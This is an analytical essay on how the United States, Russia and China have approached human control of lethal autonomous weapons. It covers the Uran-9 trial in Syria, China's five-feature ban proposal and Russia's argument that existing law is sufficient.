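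General Paul Selva, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made a firmer promise on 18 July 2017, at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of General Paul J. Selva* (2017). Senator Gary Peters told him that under the directive, the Pentagon would not allow a robot to take lethal action without a human operator in the loop. The directive contains no such rule, but Selva did not correct him. He predicted a "raucous debate" in the Pentagon about taking humans out of lethal decisions and called himself an advocate of "keeping that restriction". He did not want robots to decide whether Americans kill a person, because Americans take their values to war and the law requires proportionate and discriminate action. Scharre's *Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs Comments on Autonomous Weapons* (2017) notes that he had raised the same concern in a public talk the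 year before.

Selva's promise went further than Work's, but it was one general's view. The Pentagon's 2017 renewal did not change the directive's substance, so the directive never included the restriction that Selva wanted to keep. At the same hearing he declined to give details about autonomy in advanced air defence and in operations inside defended enemy territory, because they would expose American tools and enemy weaknesses. These are two of the areas where the pressure to let machines decide is greatest.

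### Russian plans for a robotic army

General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, told the country's Academy of Military Sciences that a fully robotic unit "capable of independently conducting military operations" might exist in the near future, and asked how Russia should fight an enemy with such units. A defence weekly printed the address in February 2013. In December 2015, Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defence, quoted the forecast, but not the question, as a sign of where America's adversaries were heading.

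In December 2014 Deputy Defence Minister Pavel Popov told the military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* that the ministry had approved a programme for advanced military robotics up to 2025, according to DefenseMirror's *Russia Approves Military Robotics Program* (2014). He gave the health of soldiers on the battlefield as one reason. A blog post, The Dragon's Tales' *Russia Aims to Have 30% of its Combat Power to be Robotic* (2016), reported that remotely controlled and robotic platforms were to supply about 30 per cent of Russian combat power within ten years. A blog is weak evidence for an official target, though the date matches Popov's programme. Because the figure included remotely controlled machines, Russia could have reached it without letting any weapon choose what to attack.

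Popov went further in a February 2016 interview with the newspaper *Moskovsky Komsomolets*, promising combat robots "able to act independently on the battlefield" in special units under a united control system (The Moscow Times, *Russian Army to Introduce New 'Robot Warriors'*, 2016). He could have meant that the robots would drive themselves or that they would choose whom to shoot.

The announcement that attracted most attention abroad came from the gunmaker Kalashnikov. On 5 July 2017 its communications director, Sofiya Ivanova, told the state news agency TASS that the firm had developed a "fully automated combat module", a gun mount with sensors and aiming equipment. The module used neural networks, software that learns from examples, to "identify targets and make decisions", according to TASS's *Kalashnikov gunmaker develops combat module based on artificial intelligence* (2017). Ivanova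 didn't specify which decisions. In August the company's director, Alexei Krivoruchko, said that the module would fit on any equipment and that he hoped to begin serial production the next year, according to DefenseMirror's *Kalashnikov To Begin Production Of Combat Module Using Neural Network Technologies* (2017). He added that the firm could not show everything openly.

Allik, Fahey and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots*, a study for an Estonian think tank, conclude that Russian military thinkers expect the "trigger" to stay in an operator's hands. Their evidence includes a paper that Russia gave the GGE in November 2017. But they can't tell whether pulling the trigger means approving a shot or authorizing a robot to carry out a whole mission autonomously within set limits. The second reading would allow a human to be out of the loop. They also find Russian writers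 less interested than Western ones in defining degrees of autonomy, which makes it hard to tell how much human control Russia is promising.

In *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, a RAND Corporation study, Marcinek and Han (2023) are more doubtful about the promise of human control. They find that the Russian military wants robots more to replace soldiers than to assist them, and that its leaders might endorse fully autonomous systems if these became technically feasible.

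### The Uran-9 in Syria

A trial of the Uran-9 in Syria showed that the machines still needed much development. The Uran-9 is a tracked robot the size of a small tank, with a 30 mm cannon and machine guns. It is meant to work in teams of three or four, up to three kilometres from its operator. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, says it has a limited ability to find and attack enemies without manual direction. But Bendett (2018), in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*, writes that people must operate it remotely while its designers work to make it more autonomous.

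Russian officials confirmed that the army had tested it in Syria. The details came from Andrei Anisimov, a senior researcher at the Defence Ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute, who spoke at a conference at the naval academy in St Petersburg in early April 2018. Bendett and Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* list the faults he reported:

- Among low-rise buildings, operators could control the robot from only 300 to 500 metres away.
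- They lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half.
- Its sensors could identify targets no more than two kilometres away, and one optical system produced false signals from the ground and the air.
- The cannon suffered six delays and one complete failure. The robot could fire it only when standing still.
- Rollers and suspension springs wore out, so the vehicle needed frequent repairs in the field.

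Anisimov concluded that such robots could not yet perform their tasks in ordinary combat. He thought unmanned systems would need another 10 to 15 years before they could fight effectively. He suggested using ground robots in the meantime for one-off assaults on fixed defences, alongside other troops and with repair crews nearby.

The trial bears on human control because the Uran-9's operators were supposed to be in the loop but lost contact with the robot 19 times. Anisimov warned that even with a working link, an operator at a safe distance might struggle to understand the robot's surroundings and respond in time. Giving the robot more autonomy would make it less dependent on the link. But Anisimov listed telling friend from foe among the unsolved problems of such robots everywhere, so letting the robot choose its own targets would have left that decision to software that couldn't yet make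 the distinction. He proposed secure communications and navigation that works without satellites, which would make the robot more reliable but wouldn't settle who decides to fire.

Despite this, Russia was moving to adopt the Uran-9 within months of Anisimov's talk, Task & Purpose reported. Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu had said that serial production of ground combat robots might start in 2018.

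### China and "intelligentized" warfare

China's leaders said less about particular weapons than about how warfare as a whole was changing. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. Most of the plan concerns science and industry, and it aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also calls for close exchange between civilian and military research, and for AI to support command decisions, war games and defence equipment. The plan promises laws and ethical norms for AI in general, but sets no rule on who may decide to fire a weapon.

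Three months later, on 18 October, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's 19th Congress that China would speed up the development of an "intelligent" military. Chinese strategists say armies first became mechanized, with tanks and aircraft, then "informatized", with networks and precision weapons, and will next become "intelligentized". The advantage will then go to the side whose machines analyze the battle and respond faster. The idea covers planning, intelligence and logistics as well as weapons, so an army could become highly intelligentized and still require a person's approval for every attack.

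Some Chinese officers doubted that people could keep up with the pace of battle. Chen Hanghui, of the army's command college in Nanjing, wrote in 2016 of a possible battlefield "singularity", when the human brain can no longer follow events and commanders have to hand most decisions to intelligent machines. Work had made a similar observation about missile defence and cyberattacks, but he used it to justify exceptions to a rule, whereas Chen's essay describes machine decisions becoming the norm. Chen was an instructor, and his essay was not official policy. Outsiders did not see an official position on human control until China's diplomats submitted a paper in Geneva in April 2018.

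In October 2018, Zeng Yi, an executive at the Chinese state-owned weapons maker Norinco, told the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, that "in future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting". He expected lethal autonomous weapons to be commonplace by 2025.

### The argument from rivals

All three countries said they were going ahead because the others were. Work told his audience at CNAS that China was investing heavily in robotics, and he quoted the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, as saying that the United States was already in the competition "whether we like it or not". Allik and colleagues report that Russia acted mainly because it believed other leading armies were pursuing robots and that it had to catch up. President Putin said in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world, and analysts often quote him to explain Russian AI weapons (Foreign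 Policy Research Institute, 2022). China's State Council plan describes AI as a new focus of international competition. At the 2018 Xiangshan Forum, Major General Ding Xiangrong of the Central Military Commission said that China should use the revolution in intelligent technology to narrow the gap with the most advanced armies.

Work also hypothesised that authoritarian rivals would go furthest in automation because they regard people as the weak link. They would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions", he suggested, as Soviet planners had done in the 1970s and 1980s. The Russian evidence supports only part of this. It shows a wish to replace soldiers, but the writers whom Allik and colleagues studied still expected to need people.

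The argument that rivals force a military to automate is strong when attacks come too fast for people to respond. If a ship's crew must approve every shot, a large enough salvo of missiles will overwhelm it. The argument is much weaker for robots that attack people on the ground, because an operator often has the few seconds needed to approve an attack and a mistake may kill civilians. The speeches tended not to distinguish between these cases.

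They also relied on thin evidence about what the rivals intended. Ivanova had told TASS that Kalashnikov's module, which the company had not yet shown, could "identify targets and make decisions". Defense One's *Russian Weapons Maker To Build AI-Directed Guns* (2017) described it as able to identify and shoot at its targets. Thirteen days after Ivanova's announcement, Peters cited the article to Selva as an example of adversaries who often don't share American ethical concerns, and so a gunmaker's publicity became a reason to reconsider American policy. Russians also relied on thin evidence about American plans. One specialist quoted by Allik and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the US armed forces expected robots to make up 30 per cent of their combat vehicles by 2030, the same share that Russia had reportedly set itself for 2025.

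Selva told Peters that the United States should study such weapons, find their vulnerabilities and exploit them, while keeping its own restriction. People who argue for matching a rival's weapons usually overlook this option. A rival's robots create a need for defences against them, but that does not show that copying them is the best defence. Work himself conceded that any lead would be brief, since the technology came from commercial firms and would be available to everyone. That makes it urgent to move first, but it also means that a country that drops a safeguard to get ahead may soon lose its lead as well.

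### Which forecasts came true

Work said in December 2015 that it would be shameful if, in ten years, the first thing through a breach in enemy defences wasn't an unmanned system, or if unmanned systems didn't outnumber Army and Marine ground units. The second expectation was easy to meet, since the Pentagon already owned thousands of small drones. The first concerns how soldiers assault a defended position, and only a major ground war would test it properly.

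Whether Russia reached 30 per cent depends on which systems count. Defence Minister Andrey Belousov reported in April 2025 that the army had received several hundred ground robots the year before, according to TASS's *Russia to step up number of ground-based robots in army* (2025). That is a small number for a front of many hundreds of kilometres, so the forecast was wrong about robot tanks. It was roughly right about remote control, and the target looks modest if small aerial drones count. The Ukrainian commander-in-chief, quoted by the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026), estimates that drones cause up to 70 per cent of all equipment losses in the war.

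Gerasimov's robotic unit that fights independently has not appeared. Russia set up a separate branch for unmanned systems in autumn 2025, but people still operate most of its drones. *Роботизация поля боя* ("Robotization of the Battlefield") (Burenok, 2025) still listed the scientific problems that Russia had to solve first. Krivoruchko's hope of mass-producing a fully automated module in 2018 seems too optimistic, since Marcinek and Han found that Russia still trailed the United States, Israel and China, and put its first armed drone into service only in late 2020. Anisimov, the most cautious of the Russians, was right about heavy ground robots but too pessimistic about unmanned systems in general, which were deciding battles within five years.

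China's target date for leading the world in AI is 2030. Whether Zeng's forecast for 2025 came true depends partly on how autonomous weapons are defined. By 2025 both sides in the war in Ukraine were using some drones that could complete an attack after losing contact with the operator, and a broad definition would count at least some of these as autonomous weapons. Almost nothing in service would qualify under the narrow definition that Chinese diplomats proposed in 2018.

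## China's call for a ban and its narrow definition, 2016 to 2025

China is the only one of the three governments that has called for a treaty against autonomous weapons. It asked for a binding protocol in 2016, announced support for a ban in 2018 and still says it wants a treaty eventually. But the ban it has proposed covers the use of these weapons, not their development, and applies only to weapons that have all five of a set of features, a combination hardly any army would want.

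### The 2016 paper

On 12 December 2016 China gave the CCW's review conference a short document, *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), which is much harsher about autonomous weapons than China's later papers. China doubted that these weapons could distinguish soldiers from civilians, called them "incapable of proportionate decisions" and expected that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for their use. It also expected them to make wars cheaper and therefore more frequent. China thought they were especially suited to dangerous missions amid nuclear, biological or chemical threats, but asked states to use them cautiously until there was a solution.

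Governments often answer such worries by pointing to weapons reviews, in which each state checks whether its own new weapons are lawful. China considered these reviews useful but insufficient, because they vary from state to state and their findings aren't binding. It therefore supported a binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons, similar to the CCW's Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. That protocol, adopted in 1995, bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not their development or production. China's support for a ban on use alone surprised some people in 2018, but it was already implicit in the model China chose in 2016.

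China wanted states to agree on a definition before they discussed anything else. It asked for a strict account of the human role and rejected two terms as vague: "human judgement", which is close to the American standard, and "meaningful human control", which many campaigners prefer. The criticism was fair in both cases, but China did not offer a stricter standard of its own.

### The announcement of April 2018

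The GGE met in Geneva from 9 to 13 April 2018. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) reports that on the last day China's delegation announced its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. At the same meeting, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel rejected any move to negotiate new law.

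When campaigners asked the Chinese delegation what the announcement covered, it replied that China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018). The campaign still added China to its list of countries calling for a ban, bringing the total to 26, with an asterisk and a note about this limit.

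Under a ban only on use, a country could still design the weapons, test them, build thousands and train its troops to use them. The treaty on chemical weapons also bans development, production and stockpiling, and its inspectors had visited Chinese sites 701 times by the end of 2024, according to an arms control white paper that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted in November 2025. Inspectors enforcing a ban only on use would have nothing to check before a war, and during one they would struggle to prove that software, rather than an operator, had picked a target. Such a ban can still discourage production, since countries have less reason to spend money on weapons they may not fire, but rivals who distrust each other have a reason to keep some in reserve.

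On the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania took the coincidence as a sign that China's diplomacy was unlikely to stop it from building such weapons. The two announcements were consistent, though, because the proposed ban did not cover development.

China's position paper for the same meeting, released only a few days earlier, is harder to reconcile with the announcement. Kania found that it no longer supported a protocol. It asked states only to consider fully how general legal norms apply, and it opposed any prejudged outcome that might impede the development of AI. It also listed the five features that China believes characterize a lethal autonomous weapon.

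### The five features

China repeated the list almost word for word in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). The first two columns of the table follow that paper, and the third gives examples of what each feature excludes.

| Feature | China's explanation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon has enough lethal payload, and the means to use it | Jammers and unarmed scout drones |
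| Autonomy | No human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task" | Weapons whose operator approves targets or steps in at any point |
| Impossibility of termination | Once the weapon has started, nobody can end the operation | Weapons with a working recall signal or off switch |
| Indiscriminate killing | The weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" | Weapons that look for a particular kind of target |
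| Evolution | The weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | Weapons whose software stays the same after launch |

In the 2022 paper, China suggests a ban only on weapons "with all of the five characteristics", so a weapon with only some of them would fall outside the ban. The paper adds that the features of an unacceptable weapon are not limited to these five. If a weapon must have every feature on the list, adding a sixth would make the banned class even smaller.

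The ban would not cover the munition that hunts tanks along a road, even with the human out of the loop. The munition is lethal, nobody intervenes after launch, and if it has no recall signal, nobody can stop it. But it doesn't kill regardless of target, since it attacks only tanks, and it doesn't teach itself new abilities in flight. It therefore has at most three of the five features. The Harpy drone, which counts as autonomous under the US directive, would also fall outside the ban because it attacks only radars and doesn't learn. Even a simple anti-personnel mine, which kills whoever steps on it without human involvement, lacks the fifth feature because it never learns.

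Soldiers also try to avoid the last three features. A weapon that killed regardless of target would kill its owner's troops. Commanders can't plan around a machine whose abilities grow unexpectedly, and they want to be able to switch it off if it malfunctions. The law of war already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, so an army that used a weapon with all five features would break existing law in almost any setting. The ban would add clarity and some stigma, but it would prohibit very little that armies can now lawfully use.

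Kania concluded that a ban of this kind could be symbolic while implicitly legitimizing highly autonomous weapons that lacked one of the features. By her reading, even limited human involvement or a failsafe for shutting a weapon down after a malfunction would take it outside the definition. The failsafe exclusion is especially generous, because a failsafe can protect people only after someone notices the fault.

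The draft the GGE discussed in 2026 used a much simpler test, which was whether a weapon can identify, select and engage targets without intervention by its operator. Delegates still argued about exceptions, and Germany wanted wording that was "broader rather than too narrow", according to a United Nations transcript. The munition in its out-of-the-loop setting would meet that test and so fall under the proposed rules, but meeting the test would not make it illegal.

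### Acceptable and unacceptable weapons

In 2018 China used the five features to define lethal autonomous weapons, so a weapon that lacked any one of them fell outside the discussion. In 2022 it used them to describe only an "unacceptable" class, which it proposed to prohibit, and it proposed to regulate a second, "acceptable" class. This was a concession, because China acknowledged that some weapons outside the proposed ban are autonomous and need rules.

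In the 2022 paper, acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but "are always under human control". People must be able to suspend them at any time, and the weapons must comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. China asked for training for the people who develop and use them, and for "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout the weapons' life cycle. But it let each country choose the measures according to its "own national situation".

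The munition with no recall signal falls into neither class. It lacks two of the five features that define an unacceptable weapon, but nobody can suspend it, as the definition of an acceptable weapon requires. China's paper contains no rule for such weapons, although they worry critics most. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), assumes that a weapon lacking any of the five features is allowed as long as it has "appropriate" human involvement. China would probably apply its scheme this way in practice. A strict reader could argue that the definition of the acceptable class rules out such a munition, but nothing in the paper would oblige a state to agree.

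Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden had also proposed in 2022 to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Their paper, as described in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter on the Geneva talks, would outlaw lethal weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The European test is easier to meet than China's, which also requires a weapon to be indiscriminate and to teach itself new abilities. But it is still narrow, because a commander who orders the launch of a drone belongs to a chain of command, whatever the drone does afterwards. China's definition is an extreme version of a common approach, which condemns a weapon that nobody plans to field and leaves the difficult cases to national rules.

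China defended its approach in the 2022 paper by arguing that an attack involves several stages, and that a weapon that performs some of them by itself doesn't necessarily cause indiscriminate harm. Autonomy in a reconnaissance drone, it said, raises no humanitarian concern if the drone takes no part in killing. General prohibitions could therefore weaken legitimate defence and even interfere with peaceful technology. China also thought that widening the subject would make it harder for states to agree. These are reasonable objections to a ban on all autonomy, but they don't explain why a weapon that nobody can control must also kill indiscriminately and be capable of self-evolution before it is banned. A ban on lethal weapons that nobody can control or stop would still allow reconnaissance drones.

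The paper was also more favourable to the technology than its 2016 predecessor, in which China warned that autonomous weapons could easily kill innocent people. China now wrote that military AI should help reduce casualties among soldiers and protect civilians. This brought China closer to the American argument that autonomy can make war less harmful, although it presented this as a goal and did not claim that current weapons achieve it.

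### What China means by human control

China had presented a wider set of principles in Geneva on 13 December 2021. Its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, called them China's first proposal to regulate military AI, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2021). The text, *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), covers strategic stability, data security and technical help for poorer countries as well as weapons, but contains neither the five features nor a proposal for a ban. Its main sentence on weapons states that they "must be under human control" and that countries must make efforts to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. China also asks countries to treat humans as ultimately responsible, to train operators and to hold people accountable.

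China promised without qualification to keep weapons under control, but on suspension it promised only "efforts". The 2022 paper was firmer, since it had to be possible to suspend a weapon for that weapon to be acceptable.

A munition with a human on the loop would satisfy China's wording, which requires that people be able to suspend a weapon but not that they approve its targets. The Lieber Institute article gives the same interpretation. Kania had also noticed that the Chinese military seemed fairly comfortable with people in a supervisory role.

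On paper, China's standard for acceptable weapons is stricter than the American one in one respect. The US directive lets officials approve a weapon that nobody can call back, if commanders exercised appropriate judgment beforehand. China's wording requires that people can suspend an acceptable weapon "at any time", which would exclude a weapon that keeps attacking after jamming cuts its link. If China applied this literally to its own forces, it would give up the autonomy most useful against an enemy with good jammers. But China addressed the paper to states in general and did not promise in it that its own army would follow the standard.

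China dismissed the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2016, and its papers of 2021 and 2022 use "human control" without "meaningful". Those papers require that somebody can stop the weapon, but they don't specify what that person must know or how much time they must have. Mako therefore goes further than the Chinese texts in writing that China insists on "meaningful human control".

The white paper of November 2025 gives a different reason for control. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, all relevant weapons must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions", and people must take ultimate responsibility. The quoted phrase suggests a concern with weapons that act against their commanders' orders, which is partly a matter of military discipline. Human Rights Watch and others worry just as much about weapons that follow orders without understanding the situation.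 Such a weapon could kill civilians because the orders were bad or because its software misidentified a bus. The white paper separately requires military AI to comply with the law of war, so China doesn't treat human control as only a matter of obedience.

### A treaty "when conditions are ripe"

China's support for a treaty became more conditional after 2018. Reaching Critical Will reported that by November 2023 China supported a binding agreement once states shared an understanding of the definition and "conditions are ripe". The Foreign Ministry repeated that phrase in its *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2024) and asked for consensus on definition and scope as soon as possible. In October 2025, its *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) supported negotiations "when the conditions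 are mature" and said that states should first seek consensus on how to characterize the weapons and what to regulate.

In 2016 China had already asked for a definition to come first, but its agreement to start negotiations now depended on getting one, in a forum where one state can block consensus. States that want a broad definition can't begin without China's agreement, and China can keep withholding it without ever opposing a treaty. Outsiders have had trouble classifying this position. The campaign listed China among the supporters of a ban in 2018, while the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* placed it in 2024 among prominent countries that opposed a treaty or were undecided.

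China showed no urgency about a ban in its documents of November 2025. The white paper's section on military AI calls for an international framework but doesn't mention a ban or the five features. Table.Media's *Arms control* (2025) noted that the white paper as a whole does not commit China to restrictions on specific weapons systems. China's *Working paper* (2025) for that month's CCW meeting welcomed further discussion and also omitted the ban. However, China had not dropped its old scheme. Mako found that China's contributions to the GGE that year still required all five features.

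### No published counterpart to the US directive

China doesn't seem to have published a domestic rule like the Pentagon's directive. Its papers describe what "countries" should do. They don't name a Chinese official who must approve an autonomous weapon, list the tests it must pass, or explain what happens when engineers change its software.

China is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to determine whether new weapons would break international law. But the Lieber Institute article points out that China discloses very little about these reviews, and that the same is true to some extent of other major powers. The white paper refers to education in military ethics and to the "necessity to establish" a quality control system and a way of responding to risks. It is unclear from this wording whether the system exists yet.

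China's army may well have secret internal rules, since it would be strange if a force that cares so much about central control had none. But outsiders have only China's diplomatic papers to work from, whereas they can criticize the American directive line by line, as Human Rights Watch did, and ask whether a given weapon went through the senior review.

This lack of domestic rules is more awkward because China argued in 2016 that national reviews could not resolve the concerns about autonomous weapons, since they varied and were not binding. In 2022 it wanted each country to choose its own measures for every weapon in the acceptable class. Almost no weapons fall into the unacceptable class, so nearly all autonomous weapons would depend on the kind of national arrangement that China had found inadequate.

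### Why China might take this position

One explanation is that China sincerely wants to limit weapons that escape control. Kania gives some grounds for believing this, citing research by Iain Johnston which shows that China has sometimes accepted arms control treaties that constrained its own forces. She also thinks the Chinese military is unlikely to release fully autonomous "killer robots", because its commanders prefer centralized control and hesitate to give even their human subordinates much freedom. The 2016 paper's blunt doubts about distinction and proportionality also suggest serious concern about the problem. But if Chinese commanders dislike uncontrollable weapons anyway, China could sincerely support a ban that would not restrain its own forces.

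Others see a deliberate effort to keep China's options open. Kania calls the position strategically ambiguous and contrasts the diplomats' definition with one in the Chinese military's 2011 dictionary, which describes an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. Because such a weapon can distinguish its targets, it falls outside the ban the diplomats propose. Kania was writing seven years after the dictionary appeared, and she cautioned that Chinese military thinking had moved on. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, likewise find "many shades of grey" in China's understanding of human–machine interaction, despite its repeated support for a ban.

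China comes closest to a reply in the 2025 white paper, where its Ministry of Foreign Affairs promises that the country "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". But in the same sentence the ministry says China is modernizing its forces in line with global military trends and its own defence needs, which leaves it free to develop whatever it thinks those needs require.

A third possibility is that China wants to put pressure on the United States while giving up little itself. Kania raised this as a question in 2018, noting that democratic societies are more sensitive to public opinion on such matters. She connected it to the Chinese military's concept of "legal warfare", which includes using law to restrict an adversary and deny it legitimacy. Later documents fit this explanation. In its 2021 paper, China told major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" or use AI to pursue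 hegemony, a word that Beijing often applies to American policy. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, reads the white paper as an attempt to shape global rules and contest American behaviour more forcefully.

This evidence shows that China uses arms control to criticize the United States, as the United States does to China, but it doesn't show that criticism was the purpose of the proposed ban. A ban based on the five features would also do little to restrict American forces, since the Pentagon could accept it without cancelling any known programme. Any pressure would have to come from headlines about China supporting a ban while Washington refused, which would persuade only people who hadn't read the definition.

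China's wish to keep its options open best explains the documents, particularly the exclusion of development from the ban and the conditions China later attached to negotiations. China may also sincerely dislike uncontrollable machines and take some pleasure in embarrassing Washington. It could make its ban much more meaningful by removing indiscriminate killing and evolution from the features that define a banned weapon, but it has not proposed this. The ban would then cover lethal weapons that operate without human control and that nobody can stop, which China already excludes from its category of acceptable weapons.

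## Russia's case for national control without new law, 2017 to 2025

Unlike China, which has asked for a narrow ban, Russia opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons, a moratorium on developing or using them, and even negotiations on rules of conduct. Russian diplomats have argued in working papers for the GGE since 2017, and in submissions to the UN Secretary-General in 2024 and 2025, that the law of war already covers these weapons and that each state should decide for itself how people control them. Many paragraphs recur almost word for word across these documents, and in June 2026 the Russian Federation (2026) was still referring other states to the 2025 submission for its principles.

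### Whether existing law is enough

All parties to the CCW accept that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Russia concludes from this that the law does not need to be "modernized or adapted" for them. In *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), it called the existing rules "sufficient".

Russia listed the main restrictions in a working paper, *Potential opportunities and limitations of military uses of lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2019). Armies may not use autonomous weapons indiscriminately or against civilians, must take precautions to protect civilians, and must keep the damage in proportion to the military need. The person who plans the operation and draws up the weapon's mission decides whether and how to use it. This puts the human decision at the planning stage. A commander who picks a stretch of road and launches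 the tank-hunting munition has already made that decision, even if nobody looks at a target afterwards.

Russia also relies on the legal reviews of new weapons that Additional Protocol I requires. It says it has a nationwide system that checks weapons at every stage of development and again in service. Unlike China, it considers such reviews adequate, and it sees no need for a common procedure. In its 2024 submission, Russia pointed out that the protocol doesn't oblige anyone to publish the results. This means outsiders can't tell whether the Russian system has ever rejected a weapon.

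Richard Moyes of Article 36 objected in 2019 that restating that the law applies "adds nothing" and can become "a comfortable mantra for states". The Red Cross agrees that the law applies, but since 2021 it has recommended that states add rules banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those that target people, and restricting the rest. The case for adding rules is strong because the law doesn't specify how long or how far a weapon may search before the commander's estimate of civilian harm is out of date.

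Russia's support for the CCW also weakens its argument against new law. In a paper for the treaty's November 2024 meeting, the Russian Federation (2024) praised the CCW's "real ability to respond to humanitarian threats" and said that it strictly observed the protocol on weapons whose fragments X-rays can't detect. When states wrote that protocol, the law already prohibited needless suffering, but they still thought a specific rule was worthwhile. Russia therefore can't object to specific rules in principle. It has to show that autonomous weapons don't need one, but it says only that it sees no "convincing reasons" for immediate restrictions.

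Russia does respond directly to one argument for a ban. Campaigners often appeal to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, phrases from a clause that a Russian delegate, Fyodor Martens, proposed at the 1899 Hague peace conference. Russia replies that these principles can't by themselves justify prohibiting a weapon. That may be true, but the Red Cross's worry about unpredictable weapons doesn't rest on conscience alone.

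Russia argues that "faithful implementation" of the existing rules would deal with the concerns about autonomous weapons. Other states would have to trust each government to apply those rules, and many don't trust Russia. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol 12 No 4* records that in November 2024 a group of 46 states expressed deep concern about reports that Russia was breaking its CCW obligations in Ukraine. Russia maintains that its forces comply strictly.

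### Control in whatever form a state chooses

Russia promises to keep autonomous weapons under human control "no matter how «advanced»" they become. According to its 2024 submission, this means that the control system should allow "a human operator or the upper-level control system" to change how the weapon operates or switch it off. This resembles a human on the loop, except that the upper-level control system could be a computer.

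Russia adds that the forms of control "should remain at the discretion of States" and may include "means other than direct control", of which it lists eight. Some would limit what a weapon can do, for example by restricting its types of target, duration and area of operation, or by ensuring that it can be deactivated in time. Others, such as making the weapon more reliable and supervising its production and disposal, have little to do with any particular attack. The Russian word *kontrol'* may partly explain the mixture, because it covers inspection as well as command. In the Russian text of its 2019 paper, Russia used the word both for human control over weapons and for checking that prototypes meet their specifications.

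The restrictions on target, duration and area are close to those in the GGE's Rolling text, so Russia disagrees with other states less about which controls are useful than about whether anyone may require them. A government that can choose any form of control, including quality inspection at the factory, can hardly break a promise to maintain control. Russia answers in *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018) that universal standards for identifying targets and ordering strikes would hardly give practical results. Amoroso and Tamburrini have a similar doubt, but states could still agree on minimum standards, or on different rules for different situations.

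### "Meaningful human control" as political language

In 2018 Russia doubted that anyone could work out how "significant" human control had to be. By 2021 it objected more broadly that "meaningful human control" was generally not relevant to the law and likely to politicize the discussion. In its 2025 submission, Russia extended this objection to the GGE's compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgement", and to "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability".

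Some of these objections contradict Russia's other statements. In 2021 it had written that limits on a weapon's tasks, targets, duration and area could make the weapon more predictable and so help it comply with the law. Russia also puts reliability first on its list of ways to exercise control.

The law of war already depends on words at least as vague as "meaningful", such as "excessive" and "feasible", and armies' lawyers apply them all the time. A new term would acquire a legal meaning if states adopted it in a treaty, as its supporters are asking them to do.

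Stop Killer Robots ties responsibility to meaningful control. Russia replies that the official who assigns the weapon its mission and orders its use is responsible, and that this official needs adequate knowledge of how the weapon works. This is one of the better parts of the Russian position, because Russia specifies who is responsible and what that person must know. It works less well when a weapon behaves in a way that even a well-trained officer couldn't have foreseen. A court could still hold the officer responsible, but many people would think that unfair, and doing so wouldn't have prevented the attack.

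According to Zysk (2023), in *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, Russia's official stance is that losing "meaningful human control" is inadmissible. Russia's papers of 2018, 2021, 2024 and 2025 don't go that far. They support human control but reject the demand that it be meaningful.

### Machines that make fewer mistakes

Russia argues that autonomous weapons could outperform human operators, hitting military targets more accurately and reducing accidental strikes on civilians. In July 2022 its ambassador in Geneva, Andrey Belousov (a namesake of the later defence minister), wrote to the GGE's chair that these weapons would be free of revenge, panic, prejudice and fear. Zysk, who quotes the letter, finds the claim about protecting civilians shallow given Russia's systematic targeting of civilians in Ukraine. Russia's conduct there is a good reason to doubt its sincerity, though a careful army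 could still use such weapons to reduce harm to civilians.

Russia offers little evidence that autonomous weapons would outperform people. Its 2018 paper compares guided and unguided bombs aimed at the same target. Guidance does make bombs more accurate, but in that example somebody has already chosen the target, so it isn't evidence of how well a machine would choose one. The same paper attributes the confusion in the GGE partly to a lack of "actually operating LAWS". If none existed, there was no record of their accuracy. In 2019 Russia presumed that "potential" autonomous weapons could outperform people, and by 2024 it was calling this "common knowledge", again without citing a trial, although the Uran-9's trial in Syria had suggested otherwise.

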